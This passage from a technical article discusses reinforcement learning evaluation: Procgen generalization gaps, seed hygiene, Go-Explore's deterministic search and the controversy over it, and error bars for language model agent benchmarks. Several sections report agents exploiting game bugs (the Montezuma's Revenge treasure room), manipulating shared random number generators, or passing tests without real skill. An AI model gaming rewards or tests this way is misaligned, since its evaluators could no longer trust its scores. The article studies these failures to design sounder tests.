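| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points. With 4,000, the deeper network nearly closed it, while the simple one still had a gap of almost 12 points. A benchmark designer therefore can't give one number of levels that is enough for a game, because the number also depends on the agent.

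The number of training seeds needed depends even more on the game. In RandomMazes, from the same paper, the agent sees only a small area around itself and has to remember where it has been. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2 percent of them but only 87.5 percent of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes. The agent in the previous study needed far fewer mazes, probably because they were smaller and it could see the whole maze at once.

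Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also tested added randomness, using 500 training levels. They either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded the agent more for varying its choices. Each method raised scores on unseen levels by more than any of four standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But the runs with added randomness lasted twice as long as the standard ones, which may explain some of the advantage. The improvement is larger than in the maze study, and Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues expect the effect to vary a lot between environments.

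### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The games are deterministic once the seed has fixed the level. The seed determines even the movements of the enemies in Chaser, which seem random. Procgen therefore relies entirely on having many levels and adds no noise during play.

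The researchers trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that they overfit strongly to small training sets in almost every case. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers think that agents learn skills on easy levels that help with harder ones.

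Another experiment imitated the way agents train on Atari games. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved through a fixed sequence of levels until it failed. In most of the games, agents became good at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked outside the fixed sequence.

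The standard test of generalization in Procgen uses 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version. The researchers deliberately chose too few levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones, so that the benchmark would show which methods generalize best from limited experience. Training on many more levels is better when the goal is just a capable agent.

### Small gaps between bad scores

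A small gap between training and test scores can mean that an agent generalizes well or that it does badly on both sets of levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing both scores with those of an agent that acts at random on the same levels.

In the Procgen game Heist, completing a level earns 10 points. Random play averages 3.54 on the 200 training levels and 3.15 on unseen ones. After 8 million steps, Keshari's agents averaged 4.42 on the training levels and 2.88 on unseen ones. After 25 million steps, with more games running in parallel, they averaged 6.94 on the training levels but 3.00 on unseen ones, still no better than random play.

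The gap between training and test scores also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. These agents normally draw each action at random from learned probabilities, which gave a gap of 1.54 after 8 million steps. When they always took the most probable action instead, both scores fell below those of random play, so the smaller gap of 0.71 was not evidence of better generalization.

### New seeds and new rules

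Unseen seeds can only test the kinds of variation that the level-building code produces. In CoinRun, the coin is always on the far right, so new levels can't show whether an agent is looking for the coin or just running right. For AI agents more broadly, *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with new rules.

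Recent research on language models suggests that new rules matter a lot. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 programs that each generate problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 types of problem and tested them on 2,500 problems of 50 other types. All four models did better on the new types after training on more types. A single program can generate endless problems, so a shortage of seeds can't explain why training on one type worked less well.

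Fresh problems can also stop being useful. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on new, easy problems of one type, it mastered them and stopped learning. Their programs therefore make the problems harder as the model improves.

Studies of agents that use software tools also suggest that training on more environments helps, with diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that an agent's average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent as the number of training environments went from 0 to 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns in an experiment with 50, 75 and 85 environments, but this evidence is weaker because the last step added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the step before.

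Training on too narrow a set can even make agents worse in other environments. This happened to language model agents in preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), although they got better at the tasks they trained on. The Procgen study gives a number of levels at which the gap closes, but none of these results gives a number of environments.

### Splitting the levels as well as the seeds

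Seed hygiene is the practice of choosing, separating, hiding and recording seeds so that agents can't benefit from knowing or reusing them. It starts before training, when the researcher sets aside seeds for testing. In Procgen, for example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses levels 0 to 199 for training and levels from 200 upward for testing. Without this split, an agent can do well on the test by recognizing levels it trained on.

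A researcher who compares many versions of an agent needs a third set of seeds for choosing between them. Choosing by test score would favor a version that happened to suit the test levels.

Different seeds can also produce the same level, especially in small puzzles. If the level-building code can produce B equally likely levels and the agent trains on N seeds, the share of test levels it has already seen is about

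1 − e^(−N/B)

With 10,000 possible levels and 5,000 training seeds, that is 39 percent, even if no seed appears in both sets.

*RLiD* (2026), which trains language agents on box-pushing puzzles, deals with this by comparing the puzzles themselves. It describes a test set of 1,024 puzzles, none with the same starting position as a puzzle used elsewhere in the project. Three training methods scored between 4.7 and 7.9 points lower on this set than on the ordinary benchmark. Repeated puzzles may not explain the whole difference, because simple puzzles are probably the most likely to repeat, so removing repeats may also make a test harder. *RLiD* also cautions that this set doesn't show whether agents can solve puzzles with a new kind of structure.

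### A fresh seed for every episode

If a program sets the same seed before every episode, the agent gets the same level each time. This is an easy mistake to make when trying to write reproducible code.

During training, researchers usually set the seed once and let the random number generator continue from one episode to the next. In Gymnasium, they can do this by passing a seed to the first reset and omitting it afterward, since passing a seed again would restart the generator. The episodes will differ from one another, but repeating the whole run with the same software and actions will produce the same episodes.

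It is better to list a separate seed for each test episode. Otherwise, an agent that survives longer in the first episode may use more random numbers and so get a different second level from the other agents.

### Parallel workers with the same random numbers

Training programs often run many copies of an environment at once, each in its own worker process. On some systems, a new process begins as a copy of the one that started it, including the state of its random number generator. Unless the program reseeds each worker's generator, 16 workers can all generate the same level. The program doesn't crash and each level looks random, so developers may not notice that the agent is seeing much less variety than they intended.

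The documentation of joblib, a Python library for parallel computing, shows how to prevent this. In its example, worker processes generate five lists of random numbers, and reseeding the generator at every call makes all five different. To make the results repeatable as well, the documentation recommends seeding each job with its own number and a root seed shared by the whole experiment.

Adding each worker's number to the root seed is an easy way to assign seeds, but it can make separate experiments share them. With a root seed of 100, ten workers numbered 0 to 9 get seeds 100 to 109. If a second experiment uses a root seed of 101, its workers get seeds 101 to 110, and nine of the ten repeat random numbers from the first experiment. The two experiments therefore provide much less independent evidence than they appear to.

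According to a copy of NumPy's documentation on GitVerse, it is unsafe to combine the root seed and worker number into one integer. The safer method is to pass both to the generator as a list. NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* describes another method, spawning, in which one generator creates others that are almost certainly independent of it and of each other.

An older version of NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation* does add the two numbers in one example, but the root seed there is a random 128-bit number, so two experiments are extremely unlikely to overlap. That version still warns programmers never to give two workers the same number.

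### Separate generators for agent and environment

Many agents use random numbers to explore. If the agent and the environment share a random number generator, each number the agent draws changes which number the environment gets next, so the agent can influence the game's random outcomes, as players do in Pokémon Red.

Suppose an agent and its environment share NumPy's older random number generator, started from seed 0, and a door in the game opens if the next number is below 0.6. The generator's first two numbers are 0.549 and 0.715. If the agent hasn't drawn a number, the environment gets 0.549 and the door opens. If the agent has drawn one for an exploratory move, the environment gets 0.715 and the door stays shut. The agent could learn to open the door by choosing whether to explore just before reaching it. Sharing a generator also makes comparisons less fair, because two agents that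 explore differently will face different levels even with the same seed.

JAX's *Pseudorandom numbers* describes a design that makes such sharing harder to do by accident. JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, has no hidden generator that the whole program uses. The programmer passes a "key" to each random function, and the same key always gives the same result. To get independent numbers, the programmer splits a key into new ones, for example one for the agent and one for the environment.

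A programmer can still make a mistake by using a key twice. If the agent's exploration and the wind in a flight simulator used the same key, the agent might always try turning left when the wind blew from the left. It could then learn a connection that exists only because of the shared key. The JAX documentation advises never reusing a key unless identical numbers are the goal.

### Seeds that stay secret until after the test

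Researchers should also record the seeds they use in testing. Procgen picks its test levels at random unless the user sets a seed, so two tests of the same agent can use different levels. Keshari compared two network designs on three different selections of unseen Heist levels. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, a researcher could have reported a statistically significant difference or none, depending on the levels selected.

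The same seed can produce a different test if the code changes. In JAX, for example, drawing three numbers together gives different values from splitting the same key and drawing them one at a time. The test record should include the software version and the code that uses the seed.

Anyone who knows a test's recorded seeds can prepare for it. Procgen's test levels are available to everyone, for example, so developers can train on them if they ignore good practice. Keeping the seeds secret prevents this, but then nobody else can check the result.

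However, the seeds need to be unpredictable only until the test is over, and other people don't need them until then. A tester can therefore keep the seeds secret, run the test outside the agent's reach, and then publish the seeds with the scores.

This still requires trusting the tester, who could try several sets of seeds and publish the one that favors a particular agent. To rule that out, the tester can choose a root seed before receiving any agents and publish its cryptographic hash, a value that is easy to calculate from the seed but very hard to reverse. After the test, the tester publishes the seed, and anyone can check that it matches the hash and then rebuild every level. A developer could find a 32-bit seed by trying every possibility, as the makers of SWAGGINZZZ did for NetHack, but a random 128-bit seed makes that search impractical.

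Once the seeds are public, the next test needs new ones, and its levels may happen to be easier or harder. Using more levels reduces this problem. If an agent can solve 80 percent of all possible levels, its score on 100 random ones will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points on 10,000. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports that a game-playing language agent continued to perform well on 32 unseen seeds. At the same 80 percent solve rate, a score based on one attempt at each of 32 levels would typically be off by about 7 points. Testers can also rerun older agents on the new seeds, so that all the agents they compare face the same levels.

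## Solving a deterministic version first

A fixed seed can be useful in training, even though it can spoil a test. A developer can make almost any simulator deterministic, search it for a solution, and then train a policy that reaches the same result when the environment varies.

The best-known method of this kind is Go-Explore, which Lehman, Clune and Stanley, then at Uber AI Labs, announced in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player collects keys and treasure in a maze of rooms full of traps. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Ordinary learning algorithms usually fail to leave the first room.

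### An archive of places to return to

Go-Explore begins by searching the deterministic game without a neural network. It shrinks each frame to a grayscale image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and treats all frames that shrink to the same image as one "cell". An archive stores each cell's saved emulator state and the best list of actions found so far for reaching it. The program then repeats four steps:

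1. Pick a cell from the archive, with some preference for promising ones.
2. Load its saved emulator state.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new route is better.

Unlike the Brute, Go-Explore groups situations that look alike into cells and can start from any cell. Because the game is deterministic, it could return to a cell by replaying a stored list of actions, but Lehman and colleagues solved the first level 45 times faster by loading saved states instead.

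Most learning agents explore by taking random actions throughout an episode. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this often keeps an agent from returning to a distant place it has already found, which they call derailment. If the way back takes 500 decisions and each has a 1 percent chance of being random, the agent completes it without a random action only about 0.7 percent of the time. Go-Explore takes no random actions until it has returned.

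The method depends on a sensible choice of cells. If they are too coarse, the program can't tell new places from old ones, and if they are too fine, the archive fills up with nearly identical frames. In their later version, Ecoffet and colleagues let the program choose the image size and number of shades by maximizing

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that a sample of recent frames falls into, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, up to a maximum of 1. With a target of 100 and a perfectly even spread, 100 cells score 1 and 400 cells score 0.5.

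In the first announcement, this search found an average of 37 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24. The best earlier method had averaged 22.

### Training backward from the end of a run

The search produces an open-loop policy, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that even a short random wait at the start can break it. They therefore use the recorded runs as demonstrations to train a neural network, using the method from Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

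This "backward algorithm" starts the agent near the end of a successful demonstration, where a few good moves are enough to earn the reward. Once the agent does about as well as the demonstration from there, the algorithm moves the starting point a little earlier, and it repeats this until the agent can play from the beginning. Because the agent learns from the game's rewards and doesn't have to copy the demonstration, it can learn to cope with noise or even find a better route.

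Suppose a reward requires 20 correct actions in a row, with three choices each time. An agent that starts at the beginning and acts at random succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. If it starts one step from the end, it needs about three attempts. Each time the start moves back one step, the agent has only one new action to learn, so it needs about 60 attempts in total, none longer than 20 steps. Salimans and Chen show that in a similar toy problem, training time grows exponentially with the distance between rewards for standard methods, but only with the square of that distance for their method of moving the start backward. Their agent, trained from a human demonstration, scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge.

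The full Go-Explore paper, released after the team's announcement, reports that training from a single demonstration succeeded in only 40 percent of attempts, whereas training from ten demonstrations succeeded in all five attempts. A single demonstration may include a jump that works only with perfect timing, while others may get past the same obstacle more safely. Go-Explore can easily produce extra demonstrations because it doesn't need a person to play the game.

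In that paper, the deterministic search averaged 57,439 points. The final networks, trained and tested with both no-op starts and sticky actions, averaged 43,763. These figures come from the version without game-specific knowledge.

### The treasure room

The difference between those two averages is a poor measure of how much the noise hurt performance, because the search had found a bug. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player normally has a short time to collect treasure before the next level begins. The bug lets the player stay there and keep collecting. Of the 57 runs that solved level 1, 51 exploited the bug.

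The researchers filtered these runs out before choosing demonstrations, so the networks didn't learn from them. The average of 57,439 may still include points from the bug. In the team's later experiments, the search averaged only 24,758 and the final networks 43,791.

It isn't surprising that so many runs found the bug, because Go-Explore keeps the highest-scoring route and uses saved states to retry repeatedly from the right spot. These abilities help it find programming errors as well as hidden keys. Filtering works only for errors that somebody has noticed, although noise in the second phase should also weed out errors that depend on exact timing, like the one in Q*bert.

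### The dispute over the first announcement

Lehman and colleagues had tested their networks only with no-op starts when they announced Go-Explore on November 26, 2018. They reported an average score of 35,410 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,347 for the previous best method. The average rose to 469,209 when they based cells on the player's position, room, level and keys, which simple code extracted from the screen.

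Critics objected that Go-Explore had solved an easier problem than the previous best agent, which had learned in a game with sticky actions and had never loaded a saved state. They thought the hard part was finding a solution while the game was noisy. The Register (2018) reported a related complaint that the method works because the game has the same layout every time, unlike the real world. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which introduced the previous best agent, had already listed access to the emulator's state and expert demonstrations as special aids and noted that progress without them was slow.

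Lehman and colleagues replied on December 3 that the final policy has to handle noise, but the method of finding it need not. They argued that most uses of reinforcement learning will involve a simulator, because agents need so much practice and can act dangerously while learning. If a rescue robot reliably finds survivors, it doesn't matter that an early stage of its training was deterministic. They accepted that this reasoning doesn't cover a robot that must learn directly in the real world, and proposed separate benchmarks for noise during testing only and noise during both training and testing.

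They also revised their results twice. The table shows the average scores, with "knowledge" meaning that the cells used the game-specific information.

| Networks and test | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, knowledge | Pitfall, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with no-ops (November 26) | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Same networks, tested with sticky actions (December 3) | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
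| Trained and tested with sticky actions (December 12) | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

The critics were right that no-ops had been too weak a test, since sticky actions lowered the first networks' scores by 45 to 85 percent. The largest drop was probably due in part to the length of the game. The knowledge-based networks had been completing 29 levels on average, so even a slightly higher risk of dying in each room would have kept them from reaching many later levels.

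The third row supports Lehman and colleagues. After training with sticky actions, the networks regained most of what they had lost in two of the three columns and a good part of it in the other. In Pitfall, one network reached 64,616 points after learning from a demonstration that scored 22,505, so it had learned more than the demonstrated route. A deterministic search can therefore lead to a policy that plays well in a noisy game.

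Lehman and colleagues conceded that the earlier method still held the record for agents trained with noise throughout. A developer with a simulator can reasonably ignore this distinction, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know which method explores better, because Go-Explore's lead could come from its archive, its saved states or both. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) concludes more broadly that a focus on one Atari game, combined with differences in training conditions such as resets and sticky actions, may have obscured the pace of progress.

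### Returning without saved states

Ecoffet and colleagues later built a version that never loads a saved state. It trains a neural network to reach a target cell, which the network receives as an extra input. Learning to reach distant targets is hard, so the program gives the network a series of nearer ones along the best known route. The network learns by playing the noisy game, so this version doesn't need a separate second phase.

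With game-specific cells, this version averaged 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. The best earlier scores with sticky actions were 11,618 and 0, but those agents had no game-specific knowledge, so this comparison isn't entirely fair either. The results still show that the archive is useful even without determinism. The network also helped with exploration, because once it had learned to get past an obstacle, it could do so again elsewhere. It discovered over four times as many cells as random actions did.

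With the same kind of knowledge, the version that used saved states still averaged 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 in Pitfall, about 18 and 5 times the scores of the version without them. The latter's scores were still rising when training ended, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

The two-phase version also worked on 11 difficult games without game-specific knowledge. The final networks, tested with sticky actions, scored higher than the deterministic search in seven games, the same in Freeway and lower in three. The largest drop in score was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the second phase being better at fine-tuning for points and partly to its use of demonstrations from ten separate searches.

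They also tried a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, with no reward until it succeeded. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore quickly found solutions for all four shelves, and the networks trained on those solutions succeeded in 99 percent of trials. Lehman and colleagues defended deterministic training for this kind of problem, although this arm existed only in a simulator.

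### Shared save files in Pokémon Red

A project that beat Pokémon Red with reinforcement learning in 2025 borrowed the idea of returning to saved states. Its agents played many copies of the game at once and ended up in very different parts of it. According to *The Swarm*, a page from the project's account, this made the training data too varied for the policy to improve, which delayed the project for months.

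The solution was to save the game whenever an agent completed a required objective, such as defeating the first gym leader, and have every other agent load that save. This method, which the developers call swarming, keeps the agents close together in the game, so they all practice the next objective at the same time.

They warn that agents trained this way may not generalize. When one agent gets past an obstacle by luck, all the others advance too, with the winner's items and Pokémon. Suppose a policy has a 10 percent chance of completing each of a game's ten objectives. Enough copies running together will complete all ten, but a single agent playing from start to finish would succeed, on average, only once in 10 billion attempts. Even with a 90 percent chance per objective, it would finish only about 35 percent of the time.

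To compensate, the developers clear the saved progress each time the agents win. The agents then have to repeat the objectives, which gives the policy more practice at the early ones. But while the agents share saves, a win by the swarm doesn't show how often one agent could finish alone. Testers can measure that by running single agents from the beginning with sharing turned off.

### How far ahead an agent has to search

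Go-Explore's search relies on random actions. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated why random exploration often works, even though it seems hopeless in a long game. They assembled 155 deterministic environments (shortened Atari games, Procgen levels and small grid worlds) and mapped every state in each one.

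They then calculated how much reward each action would bring on average if the agent acted at random for the rest of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

This suggested a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). To choose its first move, GORP tries each action several times, finishes each episode with random actions, and keeps the action with the highest average return. It then replays that move and chooses the second in the same way. Where looking one action ahead isn't enough, it compares all sequences of k actions. Like the Brute, it produces a list of actions.

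If there are A actions, the episode lasts T steps and GORP plays m episodes for each sequence, the total number of steps is

T × A^k × m × T = T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the value of H at the best choice of k and m. It measures how many steps ahead an equally difficult exhaustive search would look. With three actions, a lookahead of one step and 81 episodes per action, H is 1 + 4 = 5.

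Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway. GORP therefore needs at most about 180 million steps, compared with more than 10^25 in the worst case for a game of that length. This limit is cautious, since PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million. Random play can make a deterministic game manageable if good first moves tend to lead to better results when the remaining moves are random.

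Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues then added sticky actions to the same 155 environments in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023). GORP solved only 26, while PPO solved 96 and DQN 76. GORP fails for the same reasons as the Brute.

The researchers also tested SQIRL, which uses the same idea as GORP but trains a neural network to estimate the averages from the current state. It solved 69 environments. In more than half of the sticky-action environments, choosing the action that did best on average when followed by random play still earned at least 95 percent of the best possible return. GORP's list of actions no longer worked once noise was added, but random play still revealed much about which moves were good. This helps explain why solving a deterministic version first can work, since many good moves in the fixed game remain good in the noisy one.

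### When the fixed game has the wrong answer

The approach fails when success in the fixed game depends on luck that no policy can reproduce. In poker, no sequence of actions guarantees a particular hand. If a developer fixes the shuffle, a search can find a game in which the agent is dealt a royal flush and bets everything. Backward training would go well until the starting point of each episode moved back to before the deal. The agent would then get that hand about once in 650,000 games, so the demonstration would be useless.

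Less extreme luck can also mislead the search. If a gamble succeeds under the fixed seed, the search keeps it and discards a safer route to the same place, even one that would score higher on average in the noisy game. The agent might rediscover the safer route in the second phase, because it can depart from the demonstration, but it could easily miss that route in a game with distant rewards.

Sticky actions rarely create this problem, because a player can usually allow for a short delay. Ecoffet and colleagues report that unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their experiments, but expect it could be in other domains. They suggest exploring the noisy environment directly there. An agent that has to keep returning to a state under its own control will soon fail to do so if it first got there by luck.

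## What repeatable environments do to test scores

Both sides of the Go-Explore dispute agreed that a finished policy has to work when the game varies. A test can show this only if its episodes vary too, but testers often compute averages and error bars as though every episode were a new situation.

### A thousand episodes with 31 results

Suppose a tester runs a deterministic policy, one that always takes its highest-rated action, for 1,000 episodes of an Atari game. Each episode begins with 0 to 30 no-ops, and sticky actions are off. Episodes with the same number of no-ops then play out identically, so the 1,000 episodes produce at most 31 distinct results.

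The right width for the error bar depends on what the average is meant to describe. If the tester cares only about these 31 starts, playing each one once gives the exact average, with no sampling error. If the starts stand for a wider range of situations, the sample size is 31, not 1,000. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in the benchmark) and "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions).

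The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent results. If scores vary between starts with a standard deviation of 100 points, a tester who treats 1,000 results as independent reports an error of 100/√1,000, or 3.2 points. If only 31 of those results are independent, the correct error is 100/√31, or 18 points, and the reported error bar is about 5.7 times too narrow.

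Even 18 points is optimistic, because it is calculated as if the 31 starts were independent draws from the wider range. They are consecutive frames from a single half-second, and an agent may well get the same score from all of them, as most of the Q\*bert agents described earlier did.

A policy that draws its actions at random changes the calculation. Episodes from the same start now differ, so repeating a start does provide information, though only about the policy's own randomness. The variance of the average is roughly

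σ_b²/31 + σ_w²/1,000

where σ_b is the spread of average scores between starts and σ_w is the spread between episodes from the same start. With σ_b = 60 and σ_w = 80, the overall spread is again 100 points, but the standard error is about 11 points, still 3.5 times the naive figure. A million episodes would only bring it down to 10.8.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between starts. It is 0.36 in this example and 1 for the deterministic policy, where repeating a start adds no new information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of how stable tests of language model agents are, with tasks in place of starts.

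Repeated starts also defeat a standard safeguard against lucky scores. Researchers often report the score of the best version of an agent they saw during training, and that score is partly luck. Machado and colleagues recommend evaluating the chosen version again, independently. But a deterministic policy will get the same 31 results the second time unless the tester uses new starts.

### The situations a test stands for

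In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) define evaluation overfitting as doing well on a test without doing well across the range of conditions it is meant to represent (the "target distribution"). Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a benchmark in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. An algorithm with the best policy already written into it would beat every algorithm that learns.

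They worried mainly about designers who tune an algorithm to one environment. They considered overfitting to particular data much less of a problem in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can produce unlimited fresh data. That assumption fails in a deterministic environment, where a tester who asks for more data may get the same data again.

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy is to draw many environments from a distribution and test on new draws. Their example is an algorithm that divides the range of each measurement into cells. It normally needs the range in advance, but an adaptive version discovers it while running. On a single well-known benchmark this ability is useless, because the designer can look up the range. So they made randomized versions of Mountain Car and two other tasks, tuned each algorithm on 25 of them and tested it on 100 others. The adaptive version clearly beat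 one that used a single range wide enough for every environment, and it roughly matched one that received the correct range each time. They acknowledge that they designed the comparison to favor the adaptive version, but it still shows that a fixed benchmark can hide a useful ability.

Designers who know the distribution can still tailor an agent to it. When the distribution is only a guess at real conditions, Whiteson and colleagues suggest keeping it secret as well as the test seeds. A trusted third party then has to run the test. The researchers think this is practical for a competition but probably not for comparing agents over many years.

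### Three claims behind one score

People may read the same score as evidence that an agent can complete one particular run, complete the task from varied starts, or cope with surprises along the way.

One success is enough to support a claim about a particular run. A repeatable environment is ideal for checking such a claim because anyone can replay the actions and confirm the result, as they can with a speedrunner's input file.

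To support the claim about varied starts, the tester has to draw starts from the range the claim covers and keep them out of training. The error bar should depend on how many different starts were tested. The environment can still be deterministic after the first frame, as Procgen's games are.

A test of coping with surprises needs events that the agent can't foresee from its first observation and that call for a different action. Adding more starts doesn't supply such events. The type of surprise and the game also matter. Barsainyan and colleagues found that their changes did less harm in Boxing than in Breakout, and they suggest that this is because a boxer can recover by retreating and repositioning. When they hid much of the right half of the ring, the agents kept their opponents in the part they could see. An agent may therefore score well by avoiding the surprise rather than coping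 with it, though avoidance is also a useful skill.

### Checking what a test varies

A tester can start by counting distinct trajectories, which needs only the records of episodes already played. The policy's own randomness should be off, or every episode will look different even if the environment repeats itself. If 1,000 episodes contain 31 different sequences of observations and actions, the sample size is 31. If there are no repeats, the pool of possible episodes is probably large. If the pool held fewer than about 170,000 equally likely episodes, a sample of 1,000 would include a repeat at least 95 percent of the time. The count doesn't show whether the differences matter, since a thousand episodes that differ only in the color of the sky are all distinct but test the same thing.

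A tester can check whether a fixed list of actions is enough to score well by recording a good episode, resetting the environment as the test does, and sending the same actions without looking at the screen. If the score is the same every time, the tester can't use it to tell a skilled agent from a recording. The agent may still be skilled, since a skilled agent's actions would replay just as well. If the replay fails, that list doesn't work, but another might, and so might a separate list for each start.

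Training a policy that sees only the time step is a more thorough way to search for such a list, and researchers used it to discover that StarCraft battles could be won without observing them. Ellis and colleagues let the learning algorithm see the full state of the battle during training and withheld it only from the policy, which gave this blind policy a good chance of succeeding. A high blind score means that the benchmark rewards something other than observation. A low score is weaker evidence that observation matters, because the training algorithm may have failed to find a good list. This check also misses agents that look only once or watch the wrong thing, like the Pong player that copies its opponent's paddle.

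The next check tests the agent instead of the environment. The tester stops training and shifts the start by a few frames, or delays an occasional action. An agent that depends on exact timing will lose most of its score. The Amidar agent also lost most of its score, even though it was responding to the screen, so a large drop shows that a policy is brittle but not why. An agent can also pass by memorizing more than one route. In the maze study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that had memorized ten mazes still did well with sticky actions.

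Evaluators can test maze agents on levels built from new seeds. If an agent's score drops on these levels, it was relying on something specific to the training levels. If the two scores are close and both are well above those of random play, the agent can handle the variation that the level-building code produces, but it may still fail on anything the code never produces.

An agent that reads or predicts the random number generator could pass all of these checks. To catch it, the tester has to overwrite the generator's state mid-episode, as in the test proposed earlier for Pokémon Red.

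### Error bars for language model agents

Language model agents usually vary from run to run, but testers often run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much this affects scores. It tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions) and two temperature settings. Each combination ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task runs in total. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was used.

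The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, a researcher needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Many papers report improvements of this size from a single run.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty in a score. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview with a scaffold called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Averaging ten runs cuts the error on those 500 tasks to about 0.5 points. But if the tasks are a sample of a wider population of software bugs, the choice of tasks adds an error of about 1.5 points, which repeated runs don't reduce. Averaging ten runs then lowers the total error from 2.1 points to 1.6.

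*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to run several trials per test item and report standard errors or confidence intervals. It was written for a group of nine countries and the European Union. Agent tests are outside its formal scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

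Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. An average of 34 percent could come from an agent that always solves the same third of the tasks, or from one that solves any task about a third of the time. With five attempts, both measures would be 34 percent for the first agent, but about 87 percent and 0.5 percent for the second. DeepSWE-preview scored 52.9 and 15.5 percent, which puts it between the two.

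The chance of a long streak of passes is hard to estimate from a few trials. An agent with a 95 percent success rate passes five trials in a row 77 percent of the time, which makes it look perfect, but it passes 60 in a row only 5 percent of the time. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that simple estimates for 60-trial streaks, made from ten trials per task, were off by about 12 points on average. Estimating the success rates of all the tasks together reduced the error to 4.9 points.

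Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested coding agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared only three runs of each pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

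The finished programs kept only a third of their improvement when scored on flights from the following year. The 52 runs could not have revealed this drop, because they all used the same years of data. The 31 Atari starts have the same limitation, since repeating a test gives no information about anything the test holds fixed.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in leaderboards. They estimated how reliably 22 benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold. It was only between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, because a model's results depended on its scaffold and few benchmarks included many scaffolds. Nine of the 22 benchmarks included only two or three. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would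 have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10.

Some test scores are quite stable across repeated runs. *Jais 3* (2026) describes testing each model in a family of Arabic language models three times, and almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than a point. The largest differences tended to come from small benchmarks, including one with 100 questions.

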